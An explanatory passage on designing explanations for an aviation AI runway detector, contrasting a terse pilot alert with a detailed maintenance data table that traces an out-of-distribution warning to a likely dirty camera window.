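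EASA suggests that users with little trust in a system may ask for more information to build that trust. But the skin study shows that extra text can increase acceptance of wrong outputs as well as right ones. Developers should therefore check whether the added detail helps users reject errors, and not treat higher trust as a success in itself. EASA also notes that a malfunction warning will not increase trust, although such a warning may be the most useful explanation a pilot gets.

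### One alert for two readers

Suppose a runway detector receives camera images unlike those its developers tested. The pilot has a few seconds and needs to know what to stop relying on and what to do. An invented alert might be:

> **RUNWAY POSITION UNRELIABLE**
> Camera image outside tested conditions. Use other guidance or go around.

The alert leaves out the importance map, which would take time to read and might highlight the runway even if the estimated position were wrong. It also leaves out the detector's confidence, because a figure calibrated on familiar images may not apply to this one. The exact instruction would have to match the procedure the pilot had practised.

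A maintenance engineer reading about the same event the next day has more time and a different question, which is whether the camera needs repair. The stored data might include:

| Data | Entry |
|---|---|
| Unfamiliar-input score | Up to 3.1, with a cut-off of 2.0; above the cut-off for 14 seconds, or 140 images |
| Detector's confidence | 93% throughout |
| Effect of covering parts of the image | Covering the lower left corner reduced the score from 3.1 to 1.4 |
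| Previous three landings | Highest scores of 1.6, 1.7 and 1.9, with the same corner contributing most |
| Crew response | Acknowledged the alert after two seconds and went around |

Confidence stayed at 93%, so a warning based only on low confidence would not have been triggered. Because the problem keeps appearing in one corner, dirt or damage on the camera window is a more likely cause than the weather. Covering the corner also makes the image unnatural, so the engineer should inspect the window before replacing anything. If the window is dirty, the engineer can clean it and check whether the score returns to normal in new images.
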